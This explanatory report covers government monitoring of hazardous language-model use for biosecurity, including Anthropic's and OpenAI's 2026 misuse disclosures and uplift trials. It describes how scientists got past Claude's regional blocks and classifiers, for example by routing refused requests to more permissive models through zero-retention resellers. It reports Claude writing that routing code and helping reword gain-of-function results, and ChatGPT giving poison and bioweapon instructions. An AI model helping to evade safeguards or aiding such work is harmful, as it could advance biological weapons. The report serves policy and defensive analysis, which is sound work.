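# Government monitoring of hazardous language model use for biosecurity

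## What does it mean for a government to monitor hazardous use of language models?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks described in ordinary language, including much of a biologist's desk work. Most people use the strongest models over the internet, so their prompts pass through computers run by the developer or a cloud company. That company can check the prompts for signs that someone is trying to cause harm, and the large developers do.

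Governments see little of this. An intelligence officer who knows that a group wants a toxin cannot see whether its members are asking a chatbot about it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes five cases of possible biological misuse and refers to "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Anthropic knew of no company that had published such evidence before. Hersman and Nelson (2026) point out in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies, in turn, lack the classified intelligence that would show them which threats are real. A company analyst who notices a strange account cannot tell whether the security services already know its owner. Companies and the state have fairly well developed ways to exchange such information about cyber attacks, but Hersman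 (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that no such channel existed for biological risks.

A government monitors hazardous use of language models when it repeatedly collects information, using a settled method, about how people use the models for biological work that could do harm, and officials act on what they learn. The purpose is biosecurity, which means preventing people from using biological agents or toxins to cause harm.

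### Hazardous use, dual use and uplift

Hazardous use is any use of a language model that could help someone make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent or toxin, whatever the user intends. Misuse is hazardous use with harmful intent. Some hazardous use is not misuse because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why last year's flu vaccination protects people less well this year. A vaccine researcher asks because the answer guides the choice of the next vaccine, while an attacker might ask because existing immunity limits what a virus can do in a population. The answer is in any textbook, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal which of them is asking. The same problem arises in professional research, where the stakes are higher. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude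 to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that users do not declare a wish to kill "in a comic book kind of way".

Even an honest account from the user may not show whether hazardous use is misuse. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly assumed they were doing basic or defensive work. A government that monitors conversations can therefore count hazardous use, but it will usually need facts from outside the conversation to establish misuse, such as who the person is and where they work.

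How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other sources alone. A chatbot gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave an early account of where uplift might come from. A model can combine knowledge from scattered sources, explain it to non-experts, and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink thought later models might also help with the small unwritten adjustments that laboratory work depends on.

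Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time and asked for controlled studies. In one exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour gathering worrying information from chatbots, but no comparison group used only an ordinary internet search, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Usage logs have a similar weakness because they show what the model told the user, but not what the user could have done without it.

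Biosecurity specialists also worry about biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other biological agents. According to Sandbrink, language models mainly let more people use existing knowledge, while design tools increase what a skilled group could do. This distinction is imprecise, since a chatbot can help someone operate a design tool, and the people in Anthropic's 2026 cases were working scientists. But a government that monitored only chatbots would miss an expert who used a design tool directly.

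### Testing, screening and outbreak surveillance

Governments already examine the models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this. According to NIST, agreements with developers allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

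When evaluators test a model's capabilities, they supply the questions, so they learn what the model can do but not what the public asks it, even when they test again after release. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its own evaluations, which provide evidence of a capability but cannot show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

Synthesis screening happens later, when a laboratory orders synthetic DNA and the maker checks both the order and the customer. A White House policy of 5 November 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) summarises, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers that make both checks. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. A screener sees the order but none of the questions a customer may have asked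 a language model beforehand, and many hazardous conversations never lead to an order. Still, screening and monitoring of model use each catch some cases that the other misses. For example, someone who runs a model on a private computer avoids monitoring by AI companies but may still need to buy DNA.

Outbreak surveillance comes last in the sequence because it can find only illness that has already begun to spread. Public health agencies check hospital reports, laboratory results and sewage for unusual illness, whatever its cause. A government that monitors language model use looks for danger much earlier, when the only evidence may be the questions people ask. That evidence is weak, because a person can ask an alarming question without intending to act on it.

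### Three designs

A government could monitor language model use by receiving aggregate statistics, receiving reports of serious cases, or accessing usage data directly. Each option reveals more about individual people than the one before it.

With aggregate statistics, the government receives only totals, such as the number of requests a company's filters blocked or the number of accounts it closed. Investigators cannot use these totals to identify individual users. Anthropic already publishes the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has processed and law enforcement requests it has received, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These categories are general, so a government interested in biology would have to ask for a separate count. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment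 Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) includes misuse statistics among the data that governments could request to measure the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. It also warns that requiring companies to report the misuse they find gives them a reason to find less.

With case reports, the company looks for hazardous use itself and tells the state about the few cases it judges serious. A case report may be a referral, which identifies a particular user to the police or a security agency, or an incident report, which describes an event or a dangerous capability to a regulator and need not name anyone.

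Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed an "AI Threat Fusion Center". Companies would send it suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign targeting, but "not identifiable user logs". Firewalls would prevent this material from being used for law enforcement or regulatory penalties. Analysts might notice the same pattern at several companies, but could not refer a suspect to the police. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a lighter arrangement in which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, would be the contact point for security agencies. Under both arrangements, the government would learn only what companies notice and consider worth reporting.

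Direct access means that officials or their software examine usage data under a standing arrangement, rather than under a court order for one suspect's records. Stein and colleagues list a mild form, which uses anonymised chat logs from users who have agreed to share them. Researchers have already collected a million ChatGPT conversations in a dataset called WildChat. Stein and colleagues expect such a sample to be biased, because people who know they are sharing their chats are not typical users. This bias makes the logs nearly useless for finding biosecurity threats, since anyone planning an attack has a strong reason to refuse. Catching such a person would require access without consent, which would expose everyone else's conversations too.

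All of these designs depend on a company that can see how its model is used. Some business customers buy zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download them and run them without the developer seeing how they are used. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company often still hosts the model and processes the data, but when individuals run it on their own hardware, nobody can easily collect information at scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, pairs openness with investment in public readiness, including the ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Governments will find monitoring easier to arrange with a few large hosts than with thousands of private machines.

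### How the idea developed

The proposal that governments should monitor AI continuously is older than ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments kept being surprised by new AI products because they learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. The pressing examples at the time were facial recognition and deepfakes.

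Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measuring over time so that officials can see changes. One of their examples was Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which researchers audited commercial facial recognition systems once and found that accuracy varied with gender and skin type. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn one-off audits like this into a constant stream of results. In biosecurity, a company could measure hazardous use by counting the hazardous biology requests it blocked in March, and monitor it by repeating the count every month in the same way, which would reveal a rise that a single count can't show.

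They also wanted the capacity to be inside government. Outside contractors could do part of the work, but officials should set the objectives and keep the core data, so that the results would fit actual decisions and government would build up a technically skilled staff. They feared creating a "measurement body" with no connection to policymakers, and to avoid this they advised starting with small pilot projects that some part of government clearly needed.

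In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark asked for very little access to companies. Governments would analyse published research and commercially available products, and would not seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. Because an ordinary customer cannot read other customers' conversations, a government following the proposal would have learned almost nothing about hazardous use. In a passage on national security, however, Whittlestone and Clark allowed that industry and government might privately share confidential information about emerging threats, and case reports are one form of this sharing.

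Governments still monitor in the 2021 sense. Under a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research, officials from several agencies would jointly track progress where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). They would be monitoring the field's progress rather than what people ask chatbots.

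By 2024, when Stein and colleagues made their case, there was a large amount of data on language model use, and there were public bodies that might receive some of it. Millions of people were using the models, and the companies were screening at least part of that use. OpenAI had published reports on state-affiliated hackers and covert influence campaigns that it had found on its own service. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes, which had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release. The European Union had passed its AI Act, with provisions on monitoring after a product reaches the market (Article 72) and on serious incidents (Article 73).

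Stein and colleagues argue that testing a model before release can never be enough, because risk arises from how people use it, and users can combine it with other tools to give it abilities that no tester foresaw. Someone therefore has to monitor its use after release. Journalists, academics and campaigners had done most of this work with little access to company data, and companies had little incentive to publish what they knew, so governments were best placed to lead. Stein and colleagues propose linking information on where companies build models into products, how people use those products and what harm follows, then tying the findings to particular remedies.

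A government could obtain information about hazardous use by asking companies for it, requiring them by law to provide it, or supporting independent researchers. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, but they depend on goodwill, and the companies that answer most fully may not be typical. A legal duty covers every company, but it works only if officials already know enough to ask for the right things. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to supply specific data, has been suggested as one model.

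The evidence that monitoring works comes from other industries and is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines after they go on sale, and can add warnings or remove a product. Accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Hospital incident reporting works best when a report triggers a standard correction. All of these systems rely on a steady supply of events, many with visible victims. Biological attacks are very rare, so a government that monitored hazardous use would have to learn mostly from attempts, false alarms and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

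Stein and colleagues discuss language models in general, with examples ranging from screening job applicants to therapy. Hersman's proposed fusion centre is narrower and would handle classified and other sensitive information on national security threats. It would start with biology, where there is already relative agreement that the risks are coming.

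## What hazardous use has been seen, and how much do the models help?

Most of the public evidence on hazardous use comes from two disclosures in 2026. In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which trained scientists used Claude for biology that could also serve a weapons programme. Neither disclosure includes evidence that anyone built a weapon, and neither can show how much the models helped. The evidence on how much models help comes from experiments that give some volunteers a chatbot and the rest only the internet.

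### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic took its five cases from activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as notable rather than typical. The users were working scientists who had evaded restrictions on using Claude in certain countries. None used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

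In one case, in May 2026, a classifier (an automated filter for hazardous requests) blocked someone who wanted help with a grant application. The application proposed dual-use gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, on a mosquito-borne virus. The changes could have made the virus spread more easily, evade immunity and cause worse disease. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. The filter had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the combination of subject and institute was worrying.

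Anthropic's analysts found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a zero data retention service, which hid the content of the conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered. So Claude did not help with the blocked application, but the applicants may well have got help elsewhere.

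Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that kept no records. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had presented the job as a fix for needless refusals. The virus research also moved forward, and Claude helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal, which it would not have learned if it had stopped investigating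 at the blocked request.

A researcher working on bird flu got more help from Claude itself. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it about how the virus adapts to mammals and why it sometimes causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. The answers could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The research plan included experiments that might have created one. The plan was at an early stage, though the data suggested that the researcher's group had the virus in its laboratory.

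The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study planning, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. Anthropic based this judgement on reading the messages, and it was assessing its own product. But the judgement is consistent with what Anthropic knows of the two models, which cannot do expert-level biology.

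A reseller's customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Drafting the whole application took about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The applicant was a state-linked laboratory that described its own high-containment facilities. It wanted to find out which viral genes disable the body's defences, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. Someone could use the same findings to strengthen a virus, but the application was explicitly about weakening one, and the filter did not block it. A laboratory with such facilities presumably had people who could write a grant application,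 so Claude probably only saved them time.

In the remaining two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to catalogue and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes such as new painkillers, though the same methods could produce harmful compounds. One researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. The filter hardly interfered in either case. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting information on known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds. The company concludes that no filter can allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work in areas like this, where the user's intent is not clear from the request.

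Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. A scientist in London who asked the same questions would not have broken that rule. Anthropic names a blocked biology request as the start of its investigation only in the case of the mosquito-borne virus. In several of the other cases, it lists warning signs that have little to do with biology: randomly generated email addresses, disguised locations, and connections shared with accounts it had already banned. The five cases therefore overrepresent people whom Anthropic could catch by how they connected, and provide very little evidence about hazardous use by researchers with ordinary accounts in permitted countries.

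Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable dual-use potential. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips's report for CNN, wrongly described all 35 as potentially concerning. The analysts started from the institutions, not from hazardous questions, so the number can't be used to calculate a rate of hazardous use among Claude's users. The findings do suggest that a government that investigated scientists because of where they work would find mostly harmless research.

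### Weapons research, or scientists behind a regional block?

People who read Anthropic's report disagreed about what it had found. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, saw the report before publication. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a *New York Times* story by Volz, quotes him describing the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read the report in advance and thought it provided real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to build harmful pathogens.

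Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens all circulate naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health now, so scientists can have legitimate reasons to study them. A military institute's involvement is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, since the United States military funds research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

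The efforts to get around Anthropic's controls also have two possible explanations. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but it may equally mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their research and careers and could not get them legally. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, found the cases consistent with legitimate researchers evading regional blocks to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

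Koblentz has the better argument on the published facts. Weber called the users weapons developers, but Anthropic does not. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the *New York Times* that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning, but that the company did not know whether the research on the mosquito-borne virus was meant for weapons. Still, the innocent explanation does not easily fit everything in the report. A scientist might hide a location because of a regional block, but that would not explain keeping the names of toxins vague in a progress report, although ordinary confidentiality between rival laboratories might.

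The facts about these five people matter less to Weber's policy conclusion than to Weber's description of them. Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and wants to deny their researchers access to models this capable. Someone who accepts that premise may want to keep Claude from all virologists in those countries, including the many who have nothing to do with weapons, because outsiders cannot identify the ones who do weapons work. Koblentz's checks offer an alternative that a government could carry out if it received the names, though outside experts cannot because Anthropic withheld them.

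### Hundreds of requests to ChatGPT

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes an investigation that the *Wall Street Journal* published on 25 July 2026. The investigation drew on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI learned that hundreds of users worldwide were asking ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and no American law required it to do so.

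OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them for safety before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It refers such requests to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. It referred none of these users, so it evidently judged that none of them met that standard, but nobody outside the company can check whether it was right.

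The requests followed an upgrade to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also summarizes the *Journal*'s story, says that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release, but the company lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that employees at several AI companies had noticed a broader rise in questions about mass violence.

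It is hard to know how worried to be about "hundreds" without more detail. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of those who asked may have been curious, writing a thriller or testing the filter. CybersecAsia says it remains unclear whether the users in similar reports from other companies were malicious or stress-testing the systems. The expert review established that some answers were accurate, but not that the people who received them could have carried out the instructions. Accurate instructions may also have been available in a library.

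Scientists who test the models have also obtained hazardous answers. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot explained to him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* story. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that researchers shared more than a dozen such exchanges, involving models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One scientist who had asked for a laboratory protocol found that the response was not fully accurate. Experts quoted in the story still considered a major biological attack unlikely. These exchanges prove that a model could produce such answers, but the people asking were experts, who could write the questions and judge the answers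 better than a novice could.

### Novices and scientists

The people in the *Journal*'s story and the scientists in Anthropic's cases present a government with nearly opposite problems. Novices who ask openly for a poison are easy to find, because the request is alarming. Filters look for such requests, and an analyst can understand the conversation without knowing who the user is. But most of these people are far from being able to act on the answer, because they have no laboratory, no training and, in many cases, probably no plan. Anthropic observes that people who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated.

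The scientists already have the training, and some of them have the pathogens. If one of them meant harm, few obstacles would remain, and even modest help from a model might matter. But their requests look like those of thousands of other scientists, and a filter built for novices lets many such requests through.

How much a model helps also differs between novices and scientists. The question for novices is whether a chatbot can replace years of training, while for scientists it is whether the model saves them time or gives them ideas they would not have had. Pearl's article includes the judgement that reliable books are, for now, probably more dangerous than AI models. Researchers have been testing such claims since 2024, nearly always focusing on novices.

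### The first experiments

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes one of the first controlled studies of uplift, which the company ran in early 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned the members of each group to complete written tasks about creating a biological threat using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then its best model. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI did not consider these gains statistically significant, meaning that chance could have produced them.

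Press accounts of the study allowed a more worrying interpretation. Werdmuller, quoting one of them, notes that GPT-4 raised the students to the experts' baseline on two of the tasks. According to a footnote, the gain in total accuracy was also statistically significant for all participants combined.

In the same year, RAND, an American research institute, published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. *Bioweapons*, an unsigned research summary, reports that 12 teams spent 80 hours each on their plans, and that teams with an AI model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. With so few teams, only a very large difference could have reached statistical significance. The result rules out that GPT-4-era models transformed attack planning, but they may have helped moderately.

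Both studies are now history. They tested models that are several generations old, and neither asked anyone to do laboratory work.

### Planning trials since 2025

The developers' view changed in 2025. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI defines that level as the ability to give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats, according to BGR.

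By then, Anthropic had measured a larger effect than the 2024 studies had. Its trials gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. In a May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, the control group's plans scored 25% on average and the Claude group's scored 63%. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports the ratio as 2.53 and says it was enough for Anthropic to switch on stricter protections known as AI Safety Level 3.

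The 2.53-fold difference is in graders' scores for written plans, not in the number of successful attacks. A plan that scores 63% may fail as completely as one that scores 25% if both omit an essential step. The trial also tested the model without its safeguards, whereas a member of the public would first have had to get past filters meant to withhold this help. The result is therefore a better guide to what could happen if the filters failed or someone stole the model than to ordinary public use.

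Later desk studies found large effects too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems and up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting the models to provide dual-use information despite the safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus.

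A beginner with a current model can produce far better answers on paper, but sceptics have more doubts about whether that beginner could then do the laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that developers' tests arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks that make some people doubt the whole danger, and that resolving those doubts would probably require trials in real laboratories. Epoch AI did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections for Opus 4 because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

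### Trials in the laboratory

Two groups have since put novices in laboratories. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) recruited employees who had never done laboratory biology and asked them to make a common, harmless bacterium produce a marker molecule, a routine exercise for a trained biologist. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The researchers recorded which stages each participant completed and watched how participants used the model, the equipment and one another. The study was a pilot, useful mainly for what it taught about running such studies. The researchers argue that manual skill is often the real obstacle for an untrained person, and that a written test cannot detect whether a chatbot helps with it.

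*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use language models or the internet alone, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Only four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant.

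The group with language models did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

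This is the most informative result on novices so far. Models that multiplied beginners' scores on written problems in desk studies made at most a modest difference once beginners had to handle liquids and keep cells alive. This is good news, but it applies only to the models of mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The trial also differs from a real attack. The participants had a working laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. But an attacker might spend years on the project, recruit a friend with training, or care much more about success than a volunteer does.

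A null result with four and five successes is also weak evidence about rare individuals. The average novice fails with or without help, so a government would care more about whether a model helps the most able and persistent few. Measuring that directly would take a trial with thousands of participants.

### The newest assessments

Developers now rely on their own judgement of each new model, informed by tests and small panels of experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's scheme, explains that a model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. The model gave specific, actionable information that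 saved even experts substantial time. The company rated the catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible with filters, access controls and other protections in place.

A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if a skilled, well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, objects that this conclusion rests mostly on the impressions of possibly fewer than ten experts who worked with the model. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The experts found the model short on strategic judgement and expert-quality ideas. A panel that small can easily miss something, and different experts might have asked better questions.

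The evidence is weakest on how much the models help sophisticated users, such as the people in Anthropic's five cases. The company's 2025 tests clearly showed that its models at the time fell well short of meaningfully helping such users with dangerous research. By September 2026 it could no longer give that assurance about its newer models because the evidence had become uncertain, though it did not say that they could provide such help. The two laboratory trials cannot settle the question because neither included trained scientists. The only firm observation from real use is that Opus 5 drafted a virologist's grant application in an hour. This shows that the model works quickly, but drafting an application is very different from carrying out an experiment.

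Even with a precise measure of uplift, estimating risk requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how far they would get without AI, and at which steps the model would make the difference. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to do this for individuals or very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It combines the judgement of national security specialists with numerical estimates, partly to show which premises the experts disagree on. It deliberately excludes anthrax and misuse by states, which would each need a separate analysis, so its results do not apply to the state-supported scientists whom Anthropic found, or to most of the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons.

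## What would a government track?

The two disclosures of 2026 did not show whether hazardous use is common or growing. To find out, officials would need the same figures from every large company at regular intervals. They should also know what decision each figure would inform, because collecting data costs money and reduces privacy.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link data from three kinds of source. Companies that host models know how much people use them, and where. Companies that build applications know what people use them for. Information about incidents and their effects usually comes from observing the outside world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses these three categories. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request misuse statistics and total inference volume (how much work a model does for all its users). They note that attackers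 can learn from published misuse figures, and that AI incidents are hard to define.

Stein and colleagues do not work through a biosecurity example, so a government would have to adapt their list. It could track how much hazardous use occurs, who is involved, what stage their work has reached, how well safeguards perform, and how users move between providers.

### Volume

The basic counts are of flags, credible cases, bans and referrals. A flag is an automated mark that sends a conversation or account for further review. A credible case is a flagged account that human investigators judge to be a possible real threat.

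The number of flags helps officials judge how many reviewers a company needs. The number of credible cases indicates how many investigators with biological training the state should employ. Bans show whether companies enforce their own rules, which a regulator should know before writing stricter ones. The number of referrals helps police forces plan their staffing, and a long run of zeros might lead officials to ask whether companies refer too few cases.

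Each count should be divided by total use. If flags rise by half while the number of conversations doubles, flagged use has become a smaller share of the total. The rate can still rise because more biologists have started using the model, so the number of biology conversations would be a better denominator if companies could count them consistently. Companies should also state how much of their traffic they cannot check. Otherwise, hazardous use will appear to fall when customers switch to zero data retention.

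Ban counts are especially easy to misread. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The 2025 page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentioned the terms of service and supported-region rules. A reader cannot tell how much of the sixteenfold increase comes from a broader definition, better detection or more abuse. Neither total separates biology-related bans from other bans.

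The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. The reseller account behind the smallpox-family grant application served more than a dozen customers, while Anthropic found a single Iranian malware operation using accounts spread across 16 organisations. Report counts can also mislead, because OpenAI says it may file several reports on one user when it reports child sexual abuse material. A biosecurity agency should therefore ask how many people its referrals concern.

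### People

For each credible case, a company could record the user's apparent skill, affiliation and persistence.

Knowing how skilled users are would help a government choose between better filters, which mainly stop novices, and trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities withheld from everyone else. But AI makes skill harder to judge. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model could do technical work for either group. Similarly, a biology student who writes with a chatbot's help may look like an experienced researcher.

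Knowing a user's affiliation would help officials decide who should handle a case. An intelligence agency might take one involving a foreign military institute, while the police would take one involving a person acting alone. But users can lie about where they work. Anthropic found someone in China drafting documents for an anti-torpedo weapon while claiming to represent an American defence manufacturer. The figures also depend on where companies look. If a government asks them to watch certain institutions, they will probably find more cases there.

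Persistence is how often someone returns after a refusal or a ban. It can help investigators choose which cases to take first, and it shows whether bans work. But a company that gets better at recognising returning users will report more persistence even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Stage of work

A government could ask companies to sort cases by the broad stage at which the user wants help: background learning, planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, or release. If many users want help obtaining materials, officials might strengthen checks on suppliers. A credible case involving release would need an immediate police response.

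Cybersecurity already has a shared system of this kind. Anthropic classified its 832 accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a long-established database of attackers' methods. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deep inside a compromised network. Higher-risk attackers tended to use AI in the later, more demanding stages, but this sign was becoming less reliable as other attackers began to do the same. The database also had no category for an AI system that carries out a chain of steps by itself. Officials who design stages for biology should expect to revise them.

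A government should also avoid organising the data around a list of named pathogens. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tests of biological AI focus on what a model enables and how severe the consequences could be. Researchers can now use parts of organisms to give others new traits, so a list misses dangers that do not involve a listed organism and can create unwarranted confidence. The paper is about testing models, but its argument applies equally to sorting conversations. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

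The help someone asks for may not show how far their project has progressed. A trained scientist may need no help in the laboratory and use the model only to write up results. Users can also divide a project across conversations so that none reveals its purpose, as a group in northern Yemen did when it used Claude to develop software for guided rockets.

### Safeguard performance

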